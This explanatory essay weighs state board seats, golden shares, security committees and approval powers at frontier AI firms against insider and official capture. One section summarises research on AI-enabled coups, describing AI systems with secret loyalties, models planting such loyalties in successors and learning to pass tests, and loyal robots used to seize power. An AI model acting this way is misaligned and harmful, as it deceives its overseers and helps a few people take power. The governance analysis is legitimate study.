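# Government-appointed directors, vetoes and approval powers at AI firms: safeguard or route to political control?

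## The proposed checks and the two kinds of capture

Government-appointed directors, vetoes and approval powers are governance checks, which are legal devices that let someone other than a firm's managers and owners block, review or shape what the firm does. Governments have used such checks at airports, aircraft makers, steelworks and defense contractors. Legal scholars and politicians now discuss them for frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters want to stop founders and executives from using the technology for their own ends. Opponents expect the officials who hold the checks to use it in much the same way.

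### Who controls a company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board, and each director normally has one vote. The board hires the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and can fire the chief executive. The chief executive and staff make the day-to-day decisions, including most decisions about what an AI model can do and who gets to use it. A director therefore learns a good deal, but often late and mostly from papers written by management.

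Two leading AI firms tried to change who sits at the top of this chain. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), describes the arrangements as they then stood. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board had the final say over the business and chose its own successors. At Anthropic, a trust with five independent members could elect some of the directors and was due to elect a majority within four years. Both designs were meant to keep investors from pushing safety aside.

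In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired him at once, and many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have followed. He was back in charge a week later, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. A board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still lose if staff and funding would follow him. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also see a danger in a board that answers to no one else, since no one can correct it when it strays from its mission. One remedy they propose is to let the government choose one or two directors.

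### Four devices

A state-nominated director is a company director chosen by a government or a body it controls. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would give regulators "just one or a few seats", enough for information and some voice, and they reject a government majority. They would also accept observers, who attend board meetings but do not vote. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. government obtained the right to appoint one director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the Commerce Department, to the seat.

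A security committee is a board committee that decides on matters of national security or sensitive data, and whose members the state has chosen or approved. The United States already requires one at many defense contractors with foreign investors. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the committee must make sure that the firm protects classified information, and it must investigate and report violations. Its chairman must agree before management can appoint or replace the firm's security officer, and must send the government a compliance report every year.

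Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, counted about 400 firms with government-approved directors or proxy holders. The outside directors sit with cleared executives on a committee that Verstein called in some ways a "shadow board". The owners pick these directors, but a Pentagon agency must approve each choice and any removal. Directors who represent the foreign owner may not see classified information, even when they need it to understand the risks of the business. These committees only guard secrets against foreign owners, so a version for AI firms would need authority over what the firm's own executives do.

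A golden share carries little or no economic value but gives its holder a veto over listed decisions. Fortune (2025) traced the term to Britain in the 1980s, when the Thatcher government sold state companies and wanted to keep some say over them. The holder need not be a government; at the Russian internet company Yandex, it was a public interest foundation. The U.S. Steel deal created the first golden share held by the U.S. federal government, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review. It lets the government veto plant closures, moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad, buying competitors and cutting Nippon Steel's promised $11 billion investment. Within months, the administration used the share to stop the closure of a steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, that employed 800 people.

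The length and vagueness of the list matter a great deal. According to ECGI's *Golden shares and new state capitalism*, European judges accepted that golden shares in the energy sector could be lawful if they were limited in scope and open to court review, but repeatedly struck down broad, discretionary ones. Some writers use "golden share" more loosely. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* applies it to a partial equity stake in an AI firm, which is closer to the government equity that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Such a stake carries a claim on profits but not necessarily a veto.

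An approval power is a legal power to permit or forbid a transaction, an export or the release of a product. It comes from statute and works from outside the company. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, for instance, lets a committee of federal agencies review foreign takeovers and impose conditions, and lets the president prohibit them. *Tools of Statecraft* explains that courts may not review the president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, such as a complaint that they never saw the unclassified evidence against them. Washington obtained its golden share and board seat at U.S. Steel as conditions of an approval under this law, so a government that holds one of these devices can sometimes use it to acquire the others.

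| Device | What the holder can see | What the holder can start | What the holder can block | What the holder can delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-nominated director | Board papers and discussions | A motion, or a request for a report | Nothing without other directors' votes | A vote, if colleagues agree to wait |
| Security committee | Records within its remit | Investigations and reports to the government | Breaches of security rules; the choice of security officer | Whatever needs its sign-off |
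| Golden share | What the firm submits for consent | Nothing | Decisions on the list | The same decisions, while consent is pending |
| Approval power | Whatever the law lets the agency demand | A review | The transaction, export or release | The same, up to any legal deadline |

### Two kinds of capture

Insider capture happens when founders, executives or a small group of staff use a firm's AI to gain power for themselves, illegally or against the public interest. Capture by officials happens when people in government use control over a firm for personal, partisan or unlawful ends.

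Both phrases differ from "state capture", which economists usually use to mean private interests taking over a government. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day*, studied former communist countries where some firms had colluded with public officials to shape the rules of the game to their own advantage. In capture by officials, people in government take over a firm. The meaning of "state capture" has also broadened over time, and *State Capture Matters* notes that many scholars now count state actors among the possible captors. The two kinds of capture can also occur together, for example when an executive gives officials the use of a model and they leave him alone in return.

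### One release under each device

Suppose a frontier AI firm has finished a model that finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any before it. The chief executive plans to sell a version with safeguards and keep a second copy for himself and four colleagues, with no safeguards and no log of their requests. They could use that copy to read a competitor's files or a regulator's email. Meanwhile, an election is coming, and a minister wants the firm to give early access to the consultancy that runs his party's campaign and to deny access to a newspaper that has been investigating him.

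A state-nominated director would learn of the release from the board papers. If they mention the second copy, she can ask what it is for, put her objection in the minutes and propose that the board forbid it. Her colleagues can outvote her, though they may hesitate to overrule a government appointee. The same papers show her when the firm hopes to launch and what it needs from the government that year. If she is the minister's ally, she can mention in passing that the consultancy is still waiting. She has no veto to trade, so the firm has reason to grant the favor only if it believes that the minister can hurt or help it in some other way.

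The security committee is better placed to find the second copy, because it can question the security officer and insist on seeing access logs. It can also stop the chief executive from replacing a security officer who asks unwelcome questions. Its remit determines whether it can delay the release. A committee that served the minister could keep finding security faults until the firm closed the newspaper's account. Since much of its work is secret, other directors might never notice the pattern.

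The effect of a golden share depends almost entirely on which decisions require the holder's consent. If they include releasing models above some level of capability, the holder can refuse consent until the second copy is gone. But the holder has to know about the copy first, and a veto over releases alone would not cover a model that the chief executive keeps in house, which is the most worrying part of his plan. The minister's task is easier because he can leave a request unanswered while a competitor catches up, without giving a refusal, and leave the firm to infer the reason.

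An agency with approval power can apply one rule to every firm, and the law can require it to test the model, give reasons and decide by a fixed date. Before approving any release, an honest agency could require logs for every copy of the model, including those the firm keeps for itself. But a dishonest agency could demand both of the minister's favors and approve the competitor first. The firm could then sue if the statute allows a court to examine the agency's reasons.

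It can be hard for outsiders to tell an honest holder of these powers from a dishonest one, because both may say that the safeguards need another month. *Tools of Statecraft* credits golden shares with opening an "ongoing dialogue" in which the company can try to talk the government out of a veto. An official who wanted a favor would ask for it in the same private conversation. A financial stake can also complicate the holder's motives. OpenAI has held very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observed that the government would then have a vested interest when it weighed limits on an OpenAI release.

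Events in 2026 came fairly close to the invented case. On June 2 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the government could see a model under the scheme but could not use the order to block it. Ten days later the government used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic agreed that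 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

The restriction was temporary, but as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* pointed out, it left open who decides when a model is fit for release. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were choosing which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and the administration had still not published the framework behind it. None of these accounts describes an official asking for a favor, but without published criteria an outsider would struggle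 to tell if one had.

### The state and the people who run it

The two sides of the debate tend to mean different things by "the government". The state is an institution whose laws, courts and agencies carry on from one election to the next. The incumbents are the officials and party who currently run it, and they have interests of their own, such as winning the next election. When McDonnell and Rozenshtein call the state "the ultimate body charged with protecting the public", they are describing the institution. They also warn that governments that enter an AI arms race could become the most dangerous actors of all.

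The U.S. Steel charter shows how a legal text can blur the difference. Butler's *US Steel buyout gives Trump a new power* (2025) reported from securities filings that the listed decisions require the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" whenever he is president. At any other time, consent must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president, and an official quoted in Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) said that future presidents could also hold the veto themselves. The charter does not state this. In November 2025 Trump handed the vetoes to a Commerce Department under secretary. His letter lets that official and the new director keep their roles while they work for the government, unless he directs otherwise.

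The defense contractors' committees are closer to the institution. A standing agency vets the outside directors, who must have no earlier ties to the firm or its owner, and a former senior official told Verstein they knew of no removals in five years. This protects the directors from the owners and, to some degree, from a change of administration, but the officials who approve them may still have interests of their own. Verstein thinks the program also lets officials engage in rent-seeking (using a public position for private gain) and encourages a cozy relationship with contractors.

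Much of the dispute is therefore about how far an appointee or a veto can belong to the state without being controlled by the incumbents. The two sides also disagree about whether executives or officials are more likely to misuse a frontier AI firm, and whose misuse would be harder to reverse. They disagree about whether an unused veto still changes what a company does, and whether officials can already get what they want through contracts, clearances and emergency orders, in which case a board seat might add little. Under company law, a director also has a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the company, which may conflict with what the government that chose the director wants. Some reformers would rely on for-cause removal, which would let an appointee be removed only for stated faults such as neglect or misconduct. Their critics doubt that such a rule would hold against a determined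 president or prime minister.

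## The case for state seats and vetoes: company insiders are the greater danger

Supporters of state seats and vetoes worry that a handful of executives could soon do things that once required the cooperation of thousands of people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of this danger, examining how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. It identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. In several of its hypothetical scenarios a president seizes power, so citing the paper only as a warning about chief executives leaves out much of its argument.

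### How AI could help a few people take power

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or leak it. Davidson and his co-authors expect advanced AI to weaken this check, because a leader could replace those people with AI systems that obey only him. They call this singular loyalty, and it can come about openly. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to do the work of its senior engineers and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out orders that are wrong but not illegal, including some that make a later coup possible. In another scenario, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first.

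An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while it works for someone else. Company executives may be the people most likely to plant one. A chief executive whose AI workforce already obeys him could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successor. The army might eventually buy weapons that run on one of these models. It would test them carefully, but by then the models could have done a lot of work on how to pass the tests. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that it could be enough for 10% of the weapons to be disloyal if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

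The paper also describes exclusive access, in which a few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Rising costs could leave very few firms at the frontier. Inside each firm, managers might restrict the most dangerous models for good safety reasons, but a chief executive could still demand an unmonitored copy for himself, claiming it makes him more productive. A head of state could demand one on grounds of national security. Outsiders might never learn how capable such a model was. When the paper came out in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

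These dangers make one another worse. An openly loyal AI workforce can plant secret loyalties without any human seeing it, and exclusive access to the best research models makes it hard for anyone else to find them. In one scenario that combines several of these dangers, a company replaces all its employees with AI, makes years' worth of inventions in a few months and builds huge numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of small drones.

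All of this depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and loyal systems matter most once governments and armies rely on them. The historical evidence also points mainly to politicians. In his interview with Filan, Davidson's recent examples of democratic decline were Venezuela and Hungary, where leaders already in office removed the checks on their power. The argument about company executives rests mostly on reasoning about what the technology would make possible.

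Davidson and his co-authors recommend that companies train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into a model or get around security. They want independent auditors to check the models, training data and code for such loyalties, and security rules to bind even the most senior executives. They also say companies should tell employees, auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties what their best models can do, and should give enough people access to those models that no small group has exclusive use of them.

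The authors also want more people to share in the decisions. They recommend strong, independent boards, and contracts under which a company and a government could each refuse the other's especially dangerous projects. Regulation could require approval before certain developments or releases. They warn against merging AI development into a single centralized project unless other risks make it necessary. They do not recommend state-nominated directors, so supporters of state seats share their concern about companies but propose more state control than they do.

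### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI now

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, but its public shareholders have very little say. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that offered the shares for sale, describes two special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which elects a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A holding company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. That leaves the ordinary shares with at most 49.9% of the vote on those matters, however many Anthropic issues.

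Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one of the trust's five seats was empty in October. Eleven people, four trustees and seven founders, could therefore choose the whole board. No founder controls the company alone. If a majority of founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. But two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also the chief executive and the chair of the board, so the structure does little to separate management from oversight.

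*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It works mainly by electing and removing directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule that lets the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

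At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI has since added the chief executives of Nubank and BNY to its boards. The foundation's independence is hard to judge from outside, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes its board members as largely deferring to Altman. The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation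 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. But Altman or someone he designates decides first, so the committee may have to overrule management. California secured this commitment without a seat or a vote, in an agreement in which the attorney general promised not to object to the restructuring. The agreement also gives him regular meetings and 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, but it does not let him stop a release himself.

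### Half the shares, and as many seats as they allow

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that, in fairness, the public should own part of these companies because AI models learned from the books, songs, journalism and computer code of millions of people. He also argues that AI will affect everyone and might even escape human control, yet a handful of billionaires make the decisions with virtually no democratic input. This would be a reason for public control even if none of them ever planned a coup. Unlike the founders of an AI company, officials at least have to answer to voters.

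The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would make a company pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50% of its equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would halve everyone else's stake. If it later issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would owe the government a matching number. If it paid too little, the penalty would raise the government's target to 60%.

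The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, so it would cover many firms that do not develop frontier models. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The shares would go into a fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion.

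The president would appoint a seven-member commission from congressional leaders' lists, with the Senate's consent. The commission would vote the shares and place as many directors on each board as the shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could put these goals ahead of profit. It could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies.

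The government would receive half of every class of shares, including the special shares that some firms use to keep control. Read literally, the rule would make Anthropic issue a second founders' share and a second trust share. The commission would then hold half of the founders' 50.1% and half of the other shareholders' 49.9%, giving it half of the general vote. It would also have as many votes as the trust in choosing the majority of the board. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints directors through a special class of stock, and the bill would override the company's normal need for the foundation's written approval to issue more of it.

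Sanders expects the government to use its votes and "equal representation" on each board to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. Blocking would be easier, because half the votes can defeat a resolution that needs a majority but can't pass one. If the state's directors held half the seats and voted together, they could stop the board from approving a dangerous project, but they would need at least one more vote to fire the chief executive. They could do little about decisions that never came before the board. At a firm where the chief executive decides on releases, they would have to persuade another director to help change that rule before they could block a release.

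The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes at least every quarter. The public could then see whether the commission had supported a merger or a new director, but not what the state's directors did in board meetings. The bill also requires an annual report on the actions of commissioners who sit on company boards, but another clause bars them from sitting on those boards, so as drafted the report might have no one to cover. Sanders concedes that a major government stake in a company is "complicated".

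### Why supporters want someone inside the firm

A licensing agency could also block a dangerous release, without owning any of the company. Supporters of board seats doubt that it would act early enough. According to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, companies use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and those months could matter much more once AI does most of the research. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share-offering documents that building AI that improves AI is already the core of its strategy. An agency that reviews releases might not see a model until the company had used it to build a better one. A director could learn of the project earlier, when the board discussed its budget.

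Secrecy is another reason for state seats. A regulator needs to know roughly what a company is doing to ask good questions, and AI firms disclose little. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public. A director gets confidential papers, hears how executives answer awkward questions and can notice when their story changes between meetings.

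The firm that built a model also holds much of the knowledge needed to check it. Auditors with weaker AI, or without access to the training data, might miss a hidden loyalty. A board seat helps less with this problem, because a civil servant who held it would have the same trouble as a regulator unless technical experts worked for her.

Critics reply that boards, too, see only what managers show them. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about AI safety, had led to the decision. The board's loss of trust did not prevent his return. A state-nominated director could easily face the same problem, with strong suspicions but no evidence that would persuade anyone else.

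The best answer is to give the director sources of information that management does not control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want auditors to see a model's internals, the code that trained it and the history of changes to that code. They also want insiders' use of AI logged and whistleblowers protected. An auditor who found an unlogged copy of a model could take the evidence to the state's director, who could put it to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California does not go this far. The chair of its safety committee receives whatever the board receives about safety, so he may not see what management keeps from the board. The Sanders bill would let the commission hire staff but would not expressly give them the right to inspect models or logs.

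Even good auditors might miss a project that a chief executive ran entirely with loyal AI systems. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but they think many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. A director who insists on logs for every copy of a model could keep such a person from getting that chance, even if she could not stop a careful plotter.

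## The case against: officials will use the seats for their own ends

A state-nominated director who can inspect a firm's logs for secret copies of a model would also learn who the firm's customers are and what they use the model for. Critics of state seats expect the officials who chose the director to use that information for their own ends. They think officials will often ask for favors that are easy to get, even if officials are no worse people than executives.

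### Small stakes and political influence

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that once a government can influence business decisions, even a minority stake "functions as a powerful control mechanism regardless of the equity percentage". Its clearest example is Renault. In 2015 the French carmaker's board asked shareholders to keep a rule of one vote per share, because a new law would otherwise give double votes to long-term holders, including the state. The government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake from 15% to almost 20%, and blocked the board's resolution. Any rich investor could have bought the extra shares, but only the state could also write the law that doubled its votes. R Street overstates the case when it calls this "limitless" political control, since the government won one vote about voting rights.

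At Airbus, politicians wanted to protect jobs in their own countries. R Street concedes that the company became a real competitor to Boeing. But when production of its A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's plants would lose workers. The chief executive called the interference "a poison". R Street's third case, Deutsche Telekom, is weaker. R Street blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's remaining stake in the company, but a former monopoly has reason to protect its old copper network whoever owns it.

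People increasingly rely on AI models when they form opinions, so an AI firm could offer politicians influence over public opinion, which is more valuable to them than jobs. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns that decisions about model design and acceptable outputs would become political. For example, an official might press the firm to change what its model tells voters about a war, and few users would notice.

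A stake does not automatically bring this influence. The U.S. government became Intel's largest shareholder in August 2025, with 9.9% of the stock, but it agreed to vote for management's nominees and proposals, with few exceptions (Tierney, 2025, *Intel and the New State Capitalism*). Tierney, a law professor, objects that the public got too little control. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, describes Washington as a kind of activist investor whose small stakes bring significant leverage. Both can be true if much of that leverage comes from the government's other powers.

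The American Action Forum, another think tank that favors free markets, expects companies to exploit the arrangement too. According to its *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, government directors would be tempted to use AI firms for political ends, while the firms would use the directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. Businesses might then choose AI suppliers more for their White House connections than for the quality of their products.

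Companies already spend heavily on political goodwill. *Don't Trust Trump?* (Claypool, 2026) reports an estimate by the advocacy group Public Citizen that big technology companies and their executives had spent at least $653 million since 2024 to back Trump and the Republicans. They had no government directors on their boards, so the figure shows how much firms want favor, but not how much a government seat would add.

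The same government could also sit on the boards of competing firms. U.S. law generally bars one person from being a director of two competitors, but the government could send a different person to each. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* doubts that anyone could enforce the Sanders bill's ban on coordinating competitors when all the government's representatives have the same mandated goals. It also expects other directors to change their votes for fear of retribution, and notes that the bill would protect them from liability if they supported the government's goals. If so, government directors with half the seats might easily find the one extra vote needed to pass a motion.

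### Critics on the left and among civil libertarians

Several critics share Senator Sanders's distrust of AI billionaires. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, call the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI. But they think public ownership would give companies more influence over the government. If a public fund held Nvidia stock, its managers would want Nvidia to sell chips as much as any private investor would. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its government's action on climate change. They would prefer that the government tax the AI industry and build publicly run models to compete with it.

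Others object to the people now in office. CEPR, a left-leaning research center, argues that an AI wealth fund would give Trump "yet more power" because the Supreme Court has let him choose who runs almost every federal agency. In August 2025 the former labor secretary Robert Reich wrote in Truthdig's *Trump's 'State Capitalism'* that who would exercise the ownership rights Washington was acquiring seemed to be up to Trump's whims. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which wants workers to control the technology companies, wrote that the Sanders plan would "seat the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in their boardrooms".

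The worry also exists in Trump's own camp. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned against nationalization while Trump was considering public stakes. The concern outlasts any one president because the U.S. Steel golden share is permanent. Anyone who designs one for an AI firm therefore has to consider how the politician they trust least would use it.

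Civil-liberties groups worry about speech and privacy. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) fears that heavy regulation could leave a few government-backed firms in charge of advanced AI, with the means to censor and to "distort the production of knowledge itself". FIRE was writing about regulation in general, but government directors at those firms would make the problem worse. Huddleston and DeHaven's *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, asks whether a government stake could also become a way to get user data that the government could not otherwise obtain.

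### What politicians want from firms

Many of these objections rest on a theory that the economists Shleifer and Vishny (1994) set out in *Politicians and Firms*. They concluded that politicians often knew about the waste in state firms and kept it because it won them support. National airlines employed too many people, and some Italian state plants paid workers but never produced anything. In Greece, the entire staff of state firms could change after an election. This evidence conflicted with economists' traditional view of state firms as a cure for market failures, under governments that wanted the best for society.

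In their model, a politician and a manager bargain over *L*, the number of workers the firm hires but does not need. Each costs a wage *w*, and together they bring the politician political benefits *B(L)*. The treasury may pay the firm a net subsidy *T*, which costs the politician *C(T)* in political trouble. The manager may also pay him a bribe *b*. Before any of this, the firm earns a profit *π*, and a share *α* of it belongs to the manager and private shareholders, whom the model treats as one. The payoffs are:

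- Politician: *B(L) − C(T) + b*
- Manager: *απ + T − wL − b*

The model separates the right to the firm's profits (cash-flow rights) from the right to decide on hiring (control rights). If the manager has control, the politician has to buy the extra jobs, typically with a subsidy. He can often afford to, because he is spending taxpayers' money and his own loss from the subsidy, *C(T)*, is usually smaller than the subsidy itself, *T*. If the politician has control, he can order the hiring and make the firm's owners pay for it.

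A politician who controls a firm prefers its profits to be in private hands, because he can then make the firm spend them on useless jobs without using public money. Suppose the firm earns 100 and the treasury bears no net cost. If private owners are entitled to 90 of the profit, he can make the firm spend up to 90 on useless jobs before the owners would do better to walk away. The limit falls to 10 if they are entitled to only 10. Any further spending comes out of public money, and the finance ministry may object. Shleifer and Vishny find that, when bribes are impossible, a private firm under political control can end up with more unneeded workers than a state-owned one.

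This result counts against golden shares, which give the state control while private investors keep the profits. It slightly favors the Sanders bill, because a treasury that owned half the profits would lose money whenever an official demanded an expensive favor. Sanders and Schneier would reply that the treasury might then be too protective of the profits.

If politicians and managers could pay each other freely and trust each other to keep a bargain, hiring would not depend on who controlled the firm. They would choose whatever gave them the largest combined gain and divide it in cash. But bribery is illegal, and a politician who has taken a bribe can make the same demand again because no court will enforce the deal. Without bribes, political control produces more useless jobs than control by managers, although managers in control extract larger subsidies. A manager can reduce the waste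 by bribing a politician to drop a demand. Shleifer and Vishny treat this as another argument against political control and only a weak defense of corruption.

The model also predicts that a politician who controls a firm can extract larger bribes when more of its profit is private. Billon and Gillanders (2015) tested a simplified version in *State Ownership and Corruption*. In their full sample, a one percent increase in state ownership went with $125 less in informal payments per firm each year. This fits the prediction, but the correlation can't show that political control caused the payments.

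Shleifer and Vishny say their main limitation is that they assume what politicians want instead of deriving it from a model of politics. In a note, they allow that the politician's goal might be good for society, such as less pollution. If an official wanted safer AI releases instead of extra jobs, the same control would let him impose safety on a firm that did not want to pay for it. What the official wants may depend partly on the institutions around him. In France, an independent civil service limited how far a new government could change state firms, while a Greek government could replace even the air traffic controllers.

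### A veto and a favor, with numbers

An invented example shows the effect of a veto. Releasing a new model is worth 20 to a firm. An official wants early access for his party's campaign consultancy. Granting it would cost the firm 5, mostly by angering customers, and would be worth 3 to him. He has no money to offer.

If the official has no veto, the firm refuses the favor, because it would cost the firm 5 and is worth only 3 to him, so he would not cover the cost even if he could pay its full worth. A veto lets him threaten to block the release. The firm would rather keep 15 than lose all 20, so it gives way.

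| What happens | Firm's gain | Official's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No veto, and the firm refuses the favor | 20 | 0 |
| A veto, and the firm grants the favor | 15 | 3 |
| A veto, and the official blocks the release | 0 | 0 |
| The same, when blocking costs the official 4 | 0 | −4 |

The favor leaves the two of them with a combined 18 instead of 20. Shleifer and Vishny would not even count the official's 3 as a benefit to society, because they assume political gains come at the expense of rivals.

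Now suppose the law makes the official publish his reasons for a veto and defend them in court. If the firm refuses the favor, he can block the release only by inventing a security problem and risking a judge finding out, which leaves him 4 worse off. He loses nothing by letting it go ahead. Even if he expected the firm to give in after a week of being blocked, he would gain only 3. The firm can work this out too, so it refuses and keeps its 20.

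If the official had stood to lose only 2 by blocking, a short block could still have been worth it. The safeguard works here because he would lose more by blocking than the favor is worth to him. But in a close election, a frontier AI firm's help might be worth far more than 3.

The example assumes one firm, one favor and one meeting. Both sides know all the numbers, the firm can't expose the official, and he will carry out a threat if he loses nothing by doing so. If he dealt with six firms, he might lose 4 by blocking one but frighten the other five into doing him favors worth 15 in total. He could also avoid that loss by not answering, unless the law treated a long delay as a refusal. But a firm that could record the conversation might deter him without any court involvement.

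The release in the example is also harmless. If it would do 50 of damage to the public, an honest official's veto would save a net 30 after subtracting the firm's loss of 20, which is the benefit supporters have in mind.

An official does not always need a veto to get a favor from a firm. For example, the favor might be worth 3 to him and leave the firm 5 worse off. If he could steer a public contract worth 6 to the firm, and doing so would hurt him politically by 2, each side would gain 1 from the trade.

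### What a seat adds to a regulator's power

Defenders of state seats reply that every regulator holds this kind of power. One of their best examples comes from R Street, which accuses Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Such threats do not require a board seat. FIRE describes a legal threat over a chatbot's unfavorable ranking of Trump and believes the threat put considerable pressure on the company to revise its answers, although no lawsuit followed.

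*Tools of Statecraft* makes a similar defense of the U.S. Steel golden share, arguing that governments have long intervened in markets for national security, that many of the terms had appeared in earlier agreements, and that a company has to consent to them. But consent means less when the company needs government approval. Huddleston and DeHaven make this point about "voluntary" stakes in AI firms, which depend on the government for contracts and permits.

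In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) concede that a government loyal to Trump might push boards to enrich his family. They want Congress to oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulation. They point out that private money already floods elections even without public stakes, and they argue that AI is moving too fast to wait for a better government.

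These replies are strong against anyone who rejects state seats but would give an agency broad power to license models, though they address less well what changes when the government's representative is inside the firm.

The early information that supporters want from a board seat could also help officials put pressure on the firm. If a director learns that the firm must launch by March to raise its next round of funding, and she tells an official, the official will know when a delay would hurt the firm most. It would be hard to prevent this use of the information without also losing the benefits.

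A director also has a say in who runs the company. The American Action Forum's *The Push Toward State-Directed Capitalism Undermines Market Competition* notes that the golden share in U.S. Steel comes with a requirement that U.S. citizens hold the top management jobs. That rule does not favor one party, but a director can go further by telling colleagues that the government would find one candidate for chief executive easier to work with. If they choose that candidate, the official may never need to ask for a favor. Officials can also press for a change of leadership from outside. Before the government owned any Intel shares, Trump demanded that the company's chief executive resign, but he did so in public, where shareholders and journalists could judge the demand.

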